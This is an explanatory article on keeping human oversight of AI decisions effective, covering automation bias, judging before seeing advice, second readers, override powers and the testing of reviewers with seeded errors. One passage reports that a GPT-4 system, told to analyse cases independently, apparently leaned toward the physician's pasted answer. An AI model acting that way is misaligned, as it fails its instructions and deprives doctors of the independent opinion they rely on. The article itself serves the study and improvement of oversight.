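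The last column compares different mammograms, and nobody read them unaided, so it doesn't show exactly how much the wrong advice worsened the readings. Two smaller studies did include unaided readings. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which ten British breast-screening readers read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the median share of cancers they found fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the AI.

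The other study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, dealt with false alarms. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On the scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63 percent unremarkable without AI but only 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers called 63 percent unremarkable both times. Each of these percentages rests on only 30 readings, so the AI may influence experts more than these results suggest. Still, it makes sense that an expert would resist a false mark more easily than a missing one, since they can inspect a mark and reject it.

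### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If reviewers judge worse because they see the AI's answer too early, an obvious remedy is to make them commit to their own answer first. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think for themselves when they make a decision. Hospitals used other forms, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, before AI arrived.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three forms of cognitive forcing with ordinary AI advice. In an online experiment, 199 American adults looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them, but failed to recognise the main ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Under cognitive forcing, people either answered before seeing the suggestion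 and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people who had never seen the AI still did much better. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right. If a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, people were correct on about 72 percent of the meals where the AI was right with plain explanations, and 67 percent with forcing. An organisation that mainly fears the AI's errors might accept that loss, but one that wants the highest average accuracy gains nothing from forcing.

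The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports forcing in general more than it supports judging first. Participants found the forcing versions more complex, and people who liked and trusted a system less tended to do better when it was wrong. A deployer that chooses a review screen by asking staff which they prefer may therefore pick the one that protects least against the AI's errors. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, their rate of getting both choices right rose from 2 to 11 percent, while the rise from 3 to 6 percent among the others could be chance. All the participants were lay people paid $2.50 for 15 minutes' work, and a doctor has stronger reasons to think hard.

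### The heart-sound trial

A trial with medically trained people was less encouraging. For *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) recruited 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors and 11 experienced physicians. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI that the researchers described as 96 percent accurate. The researchers had edited the AI's recommendations so that 90 percent were right in the first block of ten, 60 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and none in the fourth. Half of the participants saw each recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

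Average accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the last block, the people who judged first scored 52 percent, compared with 65 percent for the others. Every recommendation in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants made mistakes only by ending up in agreement with the AI. Anyone who had realised that the recommendations were all wrong could have scored 100 percent by reversing them. Only 12.5 percent of the participants (six people) mentioned a decline in reliability without prompting, and 37.5 percent did so when the researchers asked whether the system had changed.

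A first judgement may have protected participants so little because they lost confidence in it, even though their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout. That confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. Participants had no outcome feedback to correct that impression.

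The trial doesn't establish that judging first does harm. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the gap of 12.5 points in the last block has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27. In that block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, so it's unclear how much of the result came from the mismatch. The blocks always came in the same order, and a drop from 90 percent to zero within 40 cases is steeper than most real faults would cause. Participants also had no patient to examine and no other test results. Even so, the trial is evidence against relying on a first judgement to protect patients from a failing system, and its participants had medical training, whereas the evidence in favour comes from tests with pictures of food.

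Recorded first judgements can still help a safety officer notice when the AI becomes less accurate. Suppose reviewers are right 80 percent of the time on their own and make their errors independently of the AI's. If the AI is 90 percent accurate on yes-or-no questions, they will agree with it in 74 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If its accuracy drops to 60 percent, agreement drops to 56 percent, and if it drops to zero, agreement drops to 20 percent. A safety officer who tracked how often first judgements matched the AI's answers would see the drop even if no reviewer had noticed a fault. Sixty first judgements a day, out of 600 cases, would be enough to reveal a fall from 74 to 56 percent within a few days. Final answers are much less useful for this because the AI has already influenced them.

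### Order when the AI is mostly right

In a randomised trial with a stronger system, order made little difference to the overall result. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 American physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who worked alone first scored 75 percent, and consulting the AI then raised their score to 82 percent. Those who could use the AI from the start scored 85 percent, a 3-point difference that could be chance (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, consulting the AI first was better by 8.9 points.

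The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial can show the drawbacks of judging first when the advice is good, but not the benefits when it is bad. Judging first took slightly longer, at 688 seconds a case against 631. Among participants who followed the instructions fully, the gap was 92 seconds.

Physicians in the trial's second group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not, and that its opinion leaned towards the physician's. A deployer that wants two separate opinions should therefore send the model the case alone and add the reviewer's answer only after the model has produced its own.

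When a reviewer changes an answer, the reason is worth recording. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms and then saw the AI's assessment. Some changed their rating because the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Reviewers could tick a reason such as "I missed this", which means they looked at the image again, or "the AI is probably right", which leaves that uncertain.

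Judging first therefore suits decisions where reviewers are good at the task unaided, a wrong output can do serious harm and there is enough time. For other decisions, a deployer can ask reviewers to judge first in a random sample of cases and use the results to monitor the system.

### When a second reader adds something

Another common safeguard is a second person. How much it adds depends on what the second reader does with the errors that the first one missed:

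P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the ideal case, in which two inspectors each find 70 percent of faults and work completely independently. Only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, of faults get past both, so together they find 91 percent. But if the second inspector misses 80 percent of what the first one missed, because both find the same faults hard or because the second is copying the first, 24 percent get past both. Adding the second inspector then raises the share of faults found from 70 to 76 percent.

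In practice, two readers' errors can be far from independent. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, after either another radiologist or a commercial AI had marked suspicious areas (one author works for the AI's maker). Out of 368 readings of breasts with cancer, the first reader missed 52 and the second reader 45. Both missed the cancer in 32 readings, compared with about six if their errors had been independent. Some cancers are hard to see, and the second readers may also have been influenced by seeing where the first reader had put no mark. The study can't separate these causes.

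People can copy advice from other people as well as from machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert.

In Cymek's two experiments, participants searched images for rare targets under slight time pressure, either alone or in pairs who took turns. Neither inspector in a pair reduced their effort when the second could not see the first one's marks. When the marks were visible, second inspectors searched for significantly less time, but they found about as many targets as first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. Pairs still found more targets than people working alone, so even a second check with visible marks was better than none. Cymek also reviews earlier studies of two people monitoring a system at the same time, and their results are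 less reassuring. In two aviation studies, pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals. In one simulated chemical plant, people in pairs checked so much less that the two together checked no more than one person alone.

For the most independence, the deployer should hide the first answer until the second reader has recorded one, and send disagreements to a third person. The TechDispatch recommends such parallel review for fast, safety-critical work, and review in sequence where there is time for deliberation. In sequential review, the second reader knows the first one's reasons and can find flaws in them. A bank can get the benefits of both if the second officer records a decision before reading the first officer's notes. It also helps if the two people work from different material, such as the application form and the original payslips.

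An AI can act as one of the two readers, as it already does in some screening programmes. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026), a study of photographs of the back of the eye, points out that arbitration can correct the AI's errors only when the human readers don't share them. A hospital choosing between two products should therefore ask which one is more accurate and which one fails on different cases from the hospital's own staff.

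Second readers should also know whether the first reader was a machine. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, telling them raised the rate at which they corrected the first reading from 13.6 to 19.1 percent. They were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong AI reading as a wrong human one. But this scrutiny also led them to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. Final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (81 percent against 85), because the AI, at the threshold the researchers had chosen, raised more false alarms than the radiologists did.

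### The two-person rule for biometric matches

European law requires two people to check an AI system's output in one situation. Remote biometric identification systems compare people's faces or other bodily features with a database, often from a distance and without their involvement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

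The rule requires both people to confirm a match, which reduces false matches but makes it more likely that true ones are missed. If the two judge independently and each accepts 20 percent of false matches, only 4 percent get through. If each accepts 90 percent of true matches, the pair accepts 81 percent. That is a sensible balance for a decision that may lead security guards to detain somebody.

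But 4 percent is optimistic. Software that searches millions of faces returns the ones most similar to the picture, so a false match will often look convincing to both people. If the second person accepts 80 percent of the false matches that fooled the first, 16 percent of all false matches get through. The word "separately" suggests two distinct checks, but the article does not expressly require the second person to work without knowing the first one's answer. A careful deployer would add that condition and have at least one of them look for evidence besides the face, such as whether the matched person could have been there at the time.

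The article also allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the requirement is disproportionate under European or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to someone losing their liberty. Agencies that rely on the exception need one fewer person to check each match, but they should be able to show that a single checker catches enough of the errors.

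### Confidence scores on the screen

Reviewers who can't check everything need to know where to look, but there is only weak evidence that showing them the AI's confidence score helps. Buçinca and colleagues tested a version in which the AI stated its confidence whenever it was unsure, and people did no better with it than with the explanation alone. This result matches the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

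An experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), suggests why. People who saw confidence scores relied on the model more when it was confident and less when it was not. But their decisions were no more accurate, because people also got wrong most of the cases on which the model was unsure. A low score can therefore lead a reviewer to stop trusting the AI without helping them find a better answer.

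The score is more useful to a reviewer who has another source of information, such as a document, a further test or a colleague. The traffic-light trial with physicians is also consistent with this, since its ratings came from outside the model whose advice the physicians were judging.

A high confidence score, such as "97%", gives a reviewer a reason not to check the output, even when it is wrong. Deployers can avoid this by using confidence to decide which cases go to which reviewer, and showing a warning only when it falls below a threshold. The TechDispatch notes that even the colours in which a decision appears can nudge an operator towards accepting it hastily, so a green tick is a poor way to display a recommendation that the operator is supposed to question.

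### Added friction

Designers can also make acceptance slower. In the food experiment, a 30-second wait worked about as well as judging first, perhaps because people formed their own view while they waited. At 600 cases a day, though, the waits would take five hours of staff time. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, cites earlier work to warn that too much disruption can add to mental load, lower performance and reduce trust.

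Friction is easier to justify when the deployer applies it selectively. A benefits agency could let officers approve a claim with one click but require them to type in the decisive fact from the claimant's documents before they refuse one. Typing the fact makes them open the document, whereas ticking a box marked "I have reviewed this case" soon becomes a reflex. Many systems put the friction in the wrong place, requiring only a click to accept an output but a written report to override it. Accepting an output should take at least as much effort as overriding it.

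### How long a proper check takes

None of this works unless reviewers have enough time, and the staffing required is easy to calculate. Suppose an agency's system produces 600 decisions a day and a proper check takes four minutes. Checking them all takes 40 hours. A person who can review attentively for six hours a day gets through 90 cases, so the agency needs seven reviewers at work each day. If leave and sickness take up 15 percent of working days, it needs to employ eight.

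The other measures require more time and more reviewers. If judging first takes one more minute per case, the total rises to 50 hours and nine reviewers. A blind second check of every case takes 80 hours and fourteen reviewers.

Now suppose the agency has only two reviewers. They have 12 hours between them, or 72 seconds per case, and the officer who signs off has not done the check the agency describes to the public. The agency might do better to have them check fewer cases properly. Say the system makes 30 errors a day, and tests show that reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors they see when they spend four minutes on each case, but 30 percent when they spend 72 seconds. (These rates are invented, and a real agency would have to measure its own.) Two reviewers can give four minutes each to 180 cases.

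| Arrangement | Errors among the cases checked | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Seven reviewers, all 600 cases, four minutes | 30 | 24 |
| Two reviewers, all 600 cases, 72 seconds | 30 | 9 |
| Two reviewers, 180 random cases, four minutes | 9 | 7 |
| Two reviewers, the 180 least certain cases, four minutes | 18 | 14 |

Selective checking works better than rushing through every case only if the agency can pick out the cases that are more likely to be wrong. The last row assumes that the 180 least certain cases contain 60 percent of the errors. Selective checking also leaves 420 people a day with a decision that no person has examined. The agency would have to admit this, and it could not use selective checking where the law requires a human decision in every case.

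The four-minute figure should come from timing experienced staff on real cases, including difficult ones, because a manager's estimate is likely to be too low. The time needed also depends on the question. The TechDispatch contrasts confirming that a picture shows someone driving, which takes a glance, with judging whether it shows a driving offence. The same calculation applies to people who approve an AI agent's actions one after another, often with far more than 600 requests.

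Organisations can give reviewers far too little time. In 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the account. Any deployer can calculate its own average by dividing the hours its reviewers worked by the number of decisions they signed.

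### The power to override and to stop

A reviewer who finds an error in time must still be able to act on it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to override an output and halt the system in a safe state, but whether they dare to do so depends on the deployer.

Between 2014 and 2019, according to the TechDispatch, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers had the formal power to change the category but little real ability to do so. They had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm, and some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Performance targets had much the same effect in Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments.

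Even a reviewer with a tolerant manager faces lopsided risks. Someone who accepts a wrong output can point to the system, whereas someone who overrides a right one stands alone. The law may not help, because, as *Augmentation or erosion?* explains, a doctor might be liable for following a wrong recommendation and also for rejecting a correct one. A few rules would make the risks more even:

- Auditors examine a random sample of acceptances as well as overrides, so that disagreeing does not attract special attention.
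- They judge an override by what the reviewer could have known at the time.
- Time spent on an override does not count against productivity targets.
- Reviewers can report a problem to someone outside their own line of management.

Reviewers can also use this power to override correct outputs, as the 13 dismissed cancers show, and a deployer that praises every override will get more overrides, including wrong ones. For serious decisions, the deployer can send each disagreement between a reviewer and the system to a second reviewer, who sees the case and both answers without knowing which came from whom. The first reviewer can still object but doesn't have to settle the disagreement alone.

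Stopping the whole system is a separate power, and the reviewer at the screen often can't be relied on to use it. Most participants in the heart-sound trial failed to notice that every recommendation had become wrong. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and providers are better placed to detect such faults, since they can monitor results across many patients. The safety officer therefore needs authority to suspend the system without waiting for a committee. Reviewers should also be able to trigger a pause, because some faults are obvious without monitoring data, such as the same patient's scan appearing under three different names.

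An escalation rule works better if it specifies a threshold, a responsible person and a deadline. If reviewers normally override about 30 of 600 outputs a day, a day with 50 is very unlikely to be chance, so the rule might require the safety officer to investigate before the next morning and suspend the system if there is no explanation by noon. This rule will miss any fault that reviewers don't recognise, which is another reason to chart first judgements alongside overrides. Faas and colleagues found that people overseeing an AI grader wanted a clear account of their responsibilities and a chance to compare notes with others doing the same job. A short daily meeting would serve both purposes, and might reveal that four people had each corrected the same error once.

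The stop button is useless if nobody can do the work while the system is off. If deciding a case by hand takes ten minutes, the agency with 600 cases a day needs 100 hours of staff time a day, or 17 people. It has seven, so its managers will be very reluctant to suspend the system. A deployer should decide in advance which cases staff will handle first, which can wait, and what happens to people in the meantime. For a benefits system, a safe state might mean that existing payments continue and no refusals go out.

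### Who takes the blame

When things go wrong anyway, investigators usually start with the person who handled the decision last. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who built and bought it.

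One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators believed the valve had closed because of a light on the control panel, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operator error featured heavily in early accounts, though the operators had read the panel in the natural way.

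The TechDispatch recommends analyzing the causes of failures. If a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why there were so many alerts and whether the procedures could have guided anyone in time. A fair objection is that blaming every failure on "the system" leaves nobody accountable, even though a reviewer who approved 600 cases without opening one has done something wrong.

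Whoever sets a condition of the review should be responsible for it. A reviewer who had four minutes per case, the original documents and the freedom to decide, but didn't look at the documents, is responsible for that failure. If the reviewer had only 72 seconds per case, the responsible person is the manager who decided that two people could check 600 cases. An approving official should answer for accepting the provider's figures without asking how reviewers had performed, and a provider should answer for leaving a known fault out of the instructions. The deployer should record who is responsible for each condition before the system goes live, while people can still refuse responsibilities they lack the means to fulfil.

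## Testing whether people understand, before and during use

To find out whether its reviewers catch the system's errors, a deployer has to give them outputs already known to be right or wrong and count how many of each they accept. Training reviewers, giving them time for each case and protecting their right to disagree may help, but the deployer still won't know whether they catch errors. It can test them on old cases before the system goes live, and again during use, when they are busy and have got used to the AI being right.

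### Surveys and certificates

Satisfaction surveys record only how confident people feel, and training certificates show only that they attended a course, though an organisation may offer these as evidence of understanding instead of test results.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes a typical gap between training and practice in *Meaningful human involvement*, its findings on automated recruitment. Software marks each candidate's score red, amber or green. A hiring manager has been trained to review all the scores and could probably recite the policy, but looks properly at the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as decisions made solely by a machine, even though a person clicked the button.

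Surveys are still worth running for other purposes. For example, reviewers may admit in an anonymous survey that they are afraid to override the system, which a skill test would not show.

### Asking people to predict failures

The easiest way to test whether people understand a system is to ask them where it will go wrong. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, suggests asking the people who assess an algorithm's output how that output changes if certain variables change, which inputs matter most, which groups the algorithm may flag more often, and how often it makes mistakes.

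A bank can turn these questions into a scored exercise. It gives a loan officer 20 old applications without the model's scores and asks, for each one, whether the model got it badly wrong. The model should have failed on half of them. If the bank used a random sample and the model was right 95 percent of the time, an officer who answered "right" every time would score 95 percent without knowing anything. With ten failures in 20, an officer who guesses will get 15 or more correct only about one time in 50.

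This tests whether people know when the system is likely to be wrong, which is only the first part of adequate understanding. They may still miss an error during a working day. In the experiment on New York flats, being better at predicting the model's output did not help people correct its large mistakes. The exercise best suits the managers who approve the system, because they never handle individual cases and their job is to know where it should not operate.

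### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known wrong output placed among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. Seeding errors comes closest to testing the ability that matters, because reviewers have to notice the error and act on it under normal conditions.

The planted errors have to be realistic, which is hard to achieve. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten scientific papers. The first set was so basic that the AI models found them immediately. Making better errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, such as removing the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Tests for people who review AI summaries need to include omissions too. If an agency plants only false statements, it won't learn whether its officers notice when a summary leaves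 out a claimant's disability. The best errors to plant are ones the system has made before, including omissions.

Seeded errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error someone thought to plant. They also have to be mixed with correct outputs. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise appear to have perfect detection.

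An error planted to test staff must never affect a real person. An agency can use an old case under an invented name and block any payment or refusal that results. Staff should know that the agency plants errors, though not when, and should learn soon after each one whether they caught it.

An agency can also plant errors before any automatic filter, to test the filter as well as the reviewer. If the filter sends only a fifth of cases to a person, even an excellent reviewer may never see most of the errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers do this and measure the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.

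### One reviewer's results

Suppose an officer at the benefits agency works through 200 old cases, 40 with wrong outputs and 160 with right ones.

| | Output wrong (40) | Output right (160) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer overrides | 30 caught | 16 false overrides |
| Officer accepts | 10 missed | 144 rightly accepted |

The officer caught 75 percent of the errors. Because the test included only 40 errors, the 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from about 60 to 86 percent. The false override rate was 10 percent, with an interval from about 6 to 16 percent.

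Signal detection theory separates two things that these rates mix together: how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and how readily they object. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI. Imagine that each output arouses some amount of suspicion in the officer, who overrides it when the suspicion passes a cut-off. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. The measure d′ ("d prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

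d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For this officer, z(0.75) is 0.674 and z(0.10) is −1.282, so d′ is about 1.96. Someone who could not tell right outputs from wrong ones would have a d′ of zero. The standard error is about 0.25, so the officer's true d′ is probably between 1.5 and 2.5.

That looks like a competent reviewer. But in real work, suppose the AI gets 5 percent of 1,000 cases wrong. There are 50 errors, and the officer catches 37.5 of them on average. There are also 950 right outputs, and the officer overturns 95. Without the officer, 50 people would get a wrong decision, and with the officer 107.5 do. (This assumes that overriding a wrong output always produces the right answer, which is generous.)

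The officer breaks even when the errors caught equal the right outputs overturned:

0.75 × 50 = false override rate × 950

The break-even false override rate is therefore about 3.9 percent, and this officer's rate is 10 percent. Sampling error doesn't change this conclusion. Even if the officer really catches 86 percent of errors and wrongly overrides only 6 percent of correct outputs, the break-even rate is 4.5 percent. The EDPS (2025) TechDispatch on human oversight defines "meaningful" oversight as involvement that improves the quality of the decisions. If all wrong decisions count equally, this officer's involvement doesn't meet that definition.

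### When the two mistakes cost different amounts

Wrong decisions rarely do equal harm. Suppose the AI's errors are refusals of people who qualify, and a false override pays someone who doesn't. If missing an error does r times as much harm as a false override, the break-even rate becomes r × 3.9 percent, and the officer does more good than harm once r exceeds about 2.5 (95 ÷ 37.5). If a false override does more harm than a missed error, the break-even rate falls. At r = 0.5, the officer would break even by overturning only about 2 percent of right outputs.

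The officer could also change the cut-off while keeping the same skill. With a d′ of 1.96, an officer who objected only when nearly certain would catch about 30 percent of errors and overturn 0.65 percent of correct outputs. That cut-off is the best one if missing an error is as bad as overturning a correct output.

| Per 1,000 cases | AI alone | Officer as tested | Same skill, stricter cut-off |
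|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 0 | 37.5 | 15 |
| Right outputs overturned | 0 | 95 | 6 |
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 107.5 | 41 |
| Harm if a missed error counts ten times as much | 500 | 220 | 356 |

When the mistakes are equally bad, only the strict officer of the three beats the AI alone by catching errors, and only slightly. When a missed error is ten times as bad, the officer as tested does far better, and the present cut-off happens to be almost ideal. So the responsible manager has to decide how bad each mistake is before the test. Otherwise the agency may retrain an officer who only needs to be told to override less often, or congratulate one who is doing harm.

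Changing the cut-off will not let this officer catch 90 percent of errors without overturning too many right outputs. Under Gan and Gan's formula, catching 90 percent while overturning 5 percent of right outputs requires a skill level (d′) of 1.282 + 1.645, or 2.93, well above the officer's likely range. The remedy is better evidence on the screen, more time, or a narrower use of the system.

Another weakness of the test is that one output in five was wrong, compared with one in 20 in real work. People object less readily when errors are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when targets are rare, people make fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms, and they look at fewer objects in each image. In one artificial baggage task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed four times as large a share of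 the targets when 1 percent of bags contained one as when 50 percent did. The officer will therefore probably catch fewer than 37.5 errors in real work and overturn fewer than 95 right outputs. A test before launch can include many errors to save time, but only seeding errors at a low rate during normal work will show what the officer does then.

### False threats in airport luggage

The longest-running use of seeded errors is in airport security. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses the button to report a suspected threat, the machine immediately shows whether it was projected. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the projected image.

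The idea is older than airport screening. In 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent, quoted by Schwaninger and Wales, wrote that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Maguire and Dunn evaluated projection for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes plans to collect each American screener's responses every three months. The European Union now requires extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold.

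The best evidence on whether the scores mean anything comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The machines inserted a threat into 2.9 percent of images. The researchers first measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of luck. About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, psychologists recommend at least 0.8, and that took 214 threats on average. A standard formula predicted these figures well:

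new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

where k is how many times longer the new test is. If benefits officers differ from one another as much as screeners do, a test with 40 seeded errors (k = 0.4) has a reliability of only about 0.48. The agency should not discipline anyone on the strength of it. Ten officers who take the same test provide 400 results between them, which is enough to put the team's catch rate within about four points.

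Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their luggage. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent better odds of finding the real item. But screeners found 79 percent of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the projected ones. The scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners with each other, or for tracking the same screeners over time, but they overstate how many real threats screeners would find.

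One reason may be that some projected threats look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one image in six contained a threat lying at an odd angle to everything around it. The effect was small, and they estimated that without these images the airport's miss rate would have risen from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. Familiarity may also matter, since scores rose over the four years and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had got better at the job or had learned to recognise the pictures. As more screeners approached the maximum score, the test became worse at distinguishing between them, and in the final half-year it took 189 threats to reach a reliability of 0.7. Seeded errors need to be replaced regularly, starting with the ones everybody catches.

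The airport study has no usable data on false alarms, so nobody could calculate d′ from it. It also tests people who search for threats without AI advice, which is a different task from reviewing a case after reading a plausible recommendation. Seeding test cases doesn't necessarily improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two readers.

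Few other workplaces handle as many cases as an airport. An officer who handles 90 cases a day, 3 percent of them containing a seeded error, will see 100 seeded errors in about 37 working days. A specialist who handles 20 cases a day, 2 percent of them seeded, will need 250 working days.

### Taking the AI away

The unaided baseline is how well the same people do the task without the AI. An organisation needs it to know whether the AI has improved decisions, and whether its staff could still recognise a wrong output if the AI became worse.

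Gan and Gan show how to compare a person's judgement with an AI's. If the two use independent evidence and combine it perfectly, the square of their joint d′ equals the sum of their squared individual d′ values. A radiologist who scores 1.5 alone and software that scores 2.0 should therefore reach 2.5 together, because 1.5² + 2.0² = 2.5². If the radiologist scores only 2.0 with the software, the hospital is paying for a review that adds nothing. The radiologist may be deferring to the software, or the two may be relying on the same features of the scan. The calculation assumes that the software reports a graded score. If it gives only a yes-or-no flag, some of the shortfall will come from the lost detail.

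A single comparison in the first week can be badly out of date by the sixth month. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm. It defines four effects to measure. Suppose people who have never used the AI are right 70 percent of the time, first-time users 80 percent, people who have used it for six months 74 percent, and people who lose it after six months 66 percent.

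- The **immediate effect** is +10 points (80 − 70).
- The **habituation effect** is −6 points (74 − 80).
- The **global effect**, the sum of those two, is +4 points (74 − 70).
- The **skilling effect** is −4 points (66 − 70).

A hospital that tested only long-term users would find that they scored 74 with the AI and 66 without it, and would report a gain of eight points. Half of that gain would be due to skill the users had lost since they started using the AI. To avoid this error, the deployer should measure people's unaided performance before launch and, if it can, introduce the AI to different teams at different times. Wang and Baiocchi also recommend withdrawing it from some people on staggered dates.

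Even a good unaided score doesn't prove that people use their skill when the AI is there. In the heart-sound trial, first answers stayed about as accurate, but final decisions got worse.

### Rechecking finished decisions

Auditors can also take a sample of decisions that reviewers have signed and work out the right answers again. Of these tests, only this one uses the errors the system really makes, including kinds that nobody thought to plant.

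But a random sample contains few AI errors. If auditors recheck 100 of the benefits officer's 1,000 cases, they will find about five, of which the officer missed one or two. That is too few to estimate the officer's catch rate. Auditors can learn much more about the other mistake, overriding correct outputs, by sampling overrides separately. Of 100 overrides by this officer, about 72 would turn out to be wrong, and the auditors would see the problem in a day. Missed errors remain hard to find because they make up only about 1.4 percent of the outputs the officer accepted.

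Auditors can be influenced in the same way as reviewers, so they should decide each case before they see what the AI and the officer concluded. Some cases, though, have no correct answer for an auditor to find. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which a provider's fairness standard may count as a warning sign. The overseer often has discretion to decide whether the difference is unfair, which makes it hard to show afterwards that automation bias affected their judgement.

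### What an override rate can't reveal

Override rates are popular because the software records them anyway. The rate depends on three things at once:

override rate = (error rate × catch rate) + (share of right outputs × false override rate)

Suppose reviewers in two offices each override 1 percent of the AI's outputs and almost never override a correct one. In the first office, the AI is wrong in 1.1 percent of cases and reviewers catch about nine errors in ten. In the second, the AI is wrong in 10 percent of cases and reviewers catch one error in ten. Although the override rates are the same, about one person in 1,000 gets a wrong decision from the first office, compared with 90 in 1,000 from the second.

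A low override rate can also be a sign of fear. The Dutch authority reports that advisers in Poland's employment service rarely went against the algorithm. Their handbook warned that the system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer telling staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". A high rate is just as hard to interpret. The benefits officer overrides 13 percent of outputs, which an inspector might take as a sign of independence.

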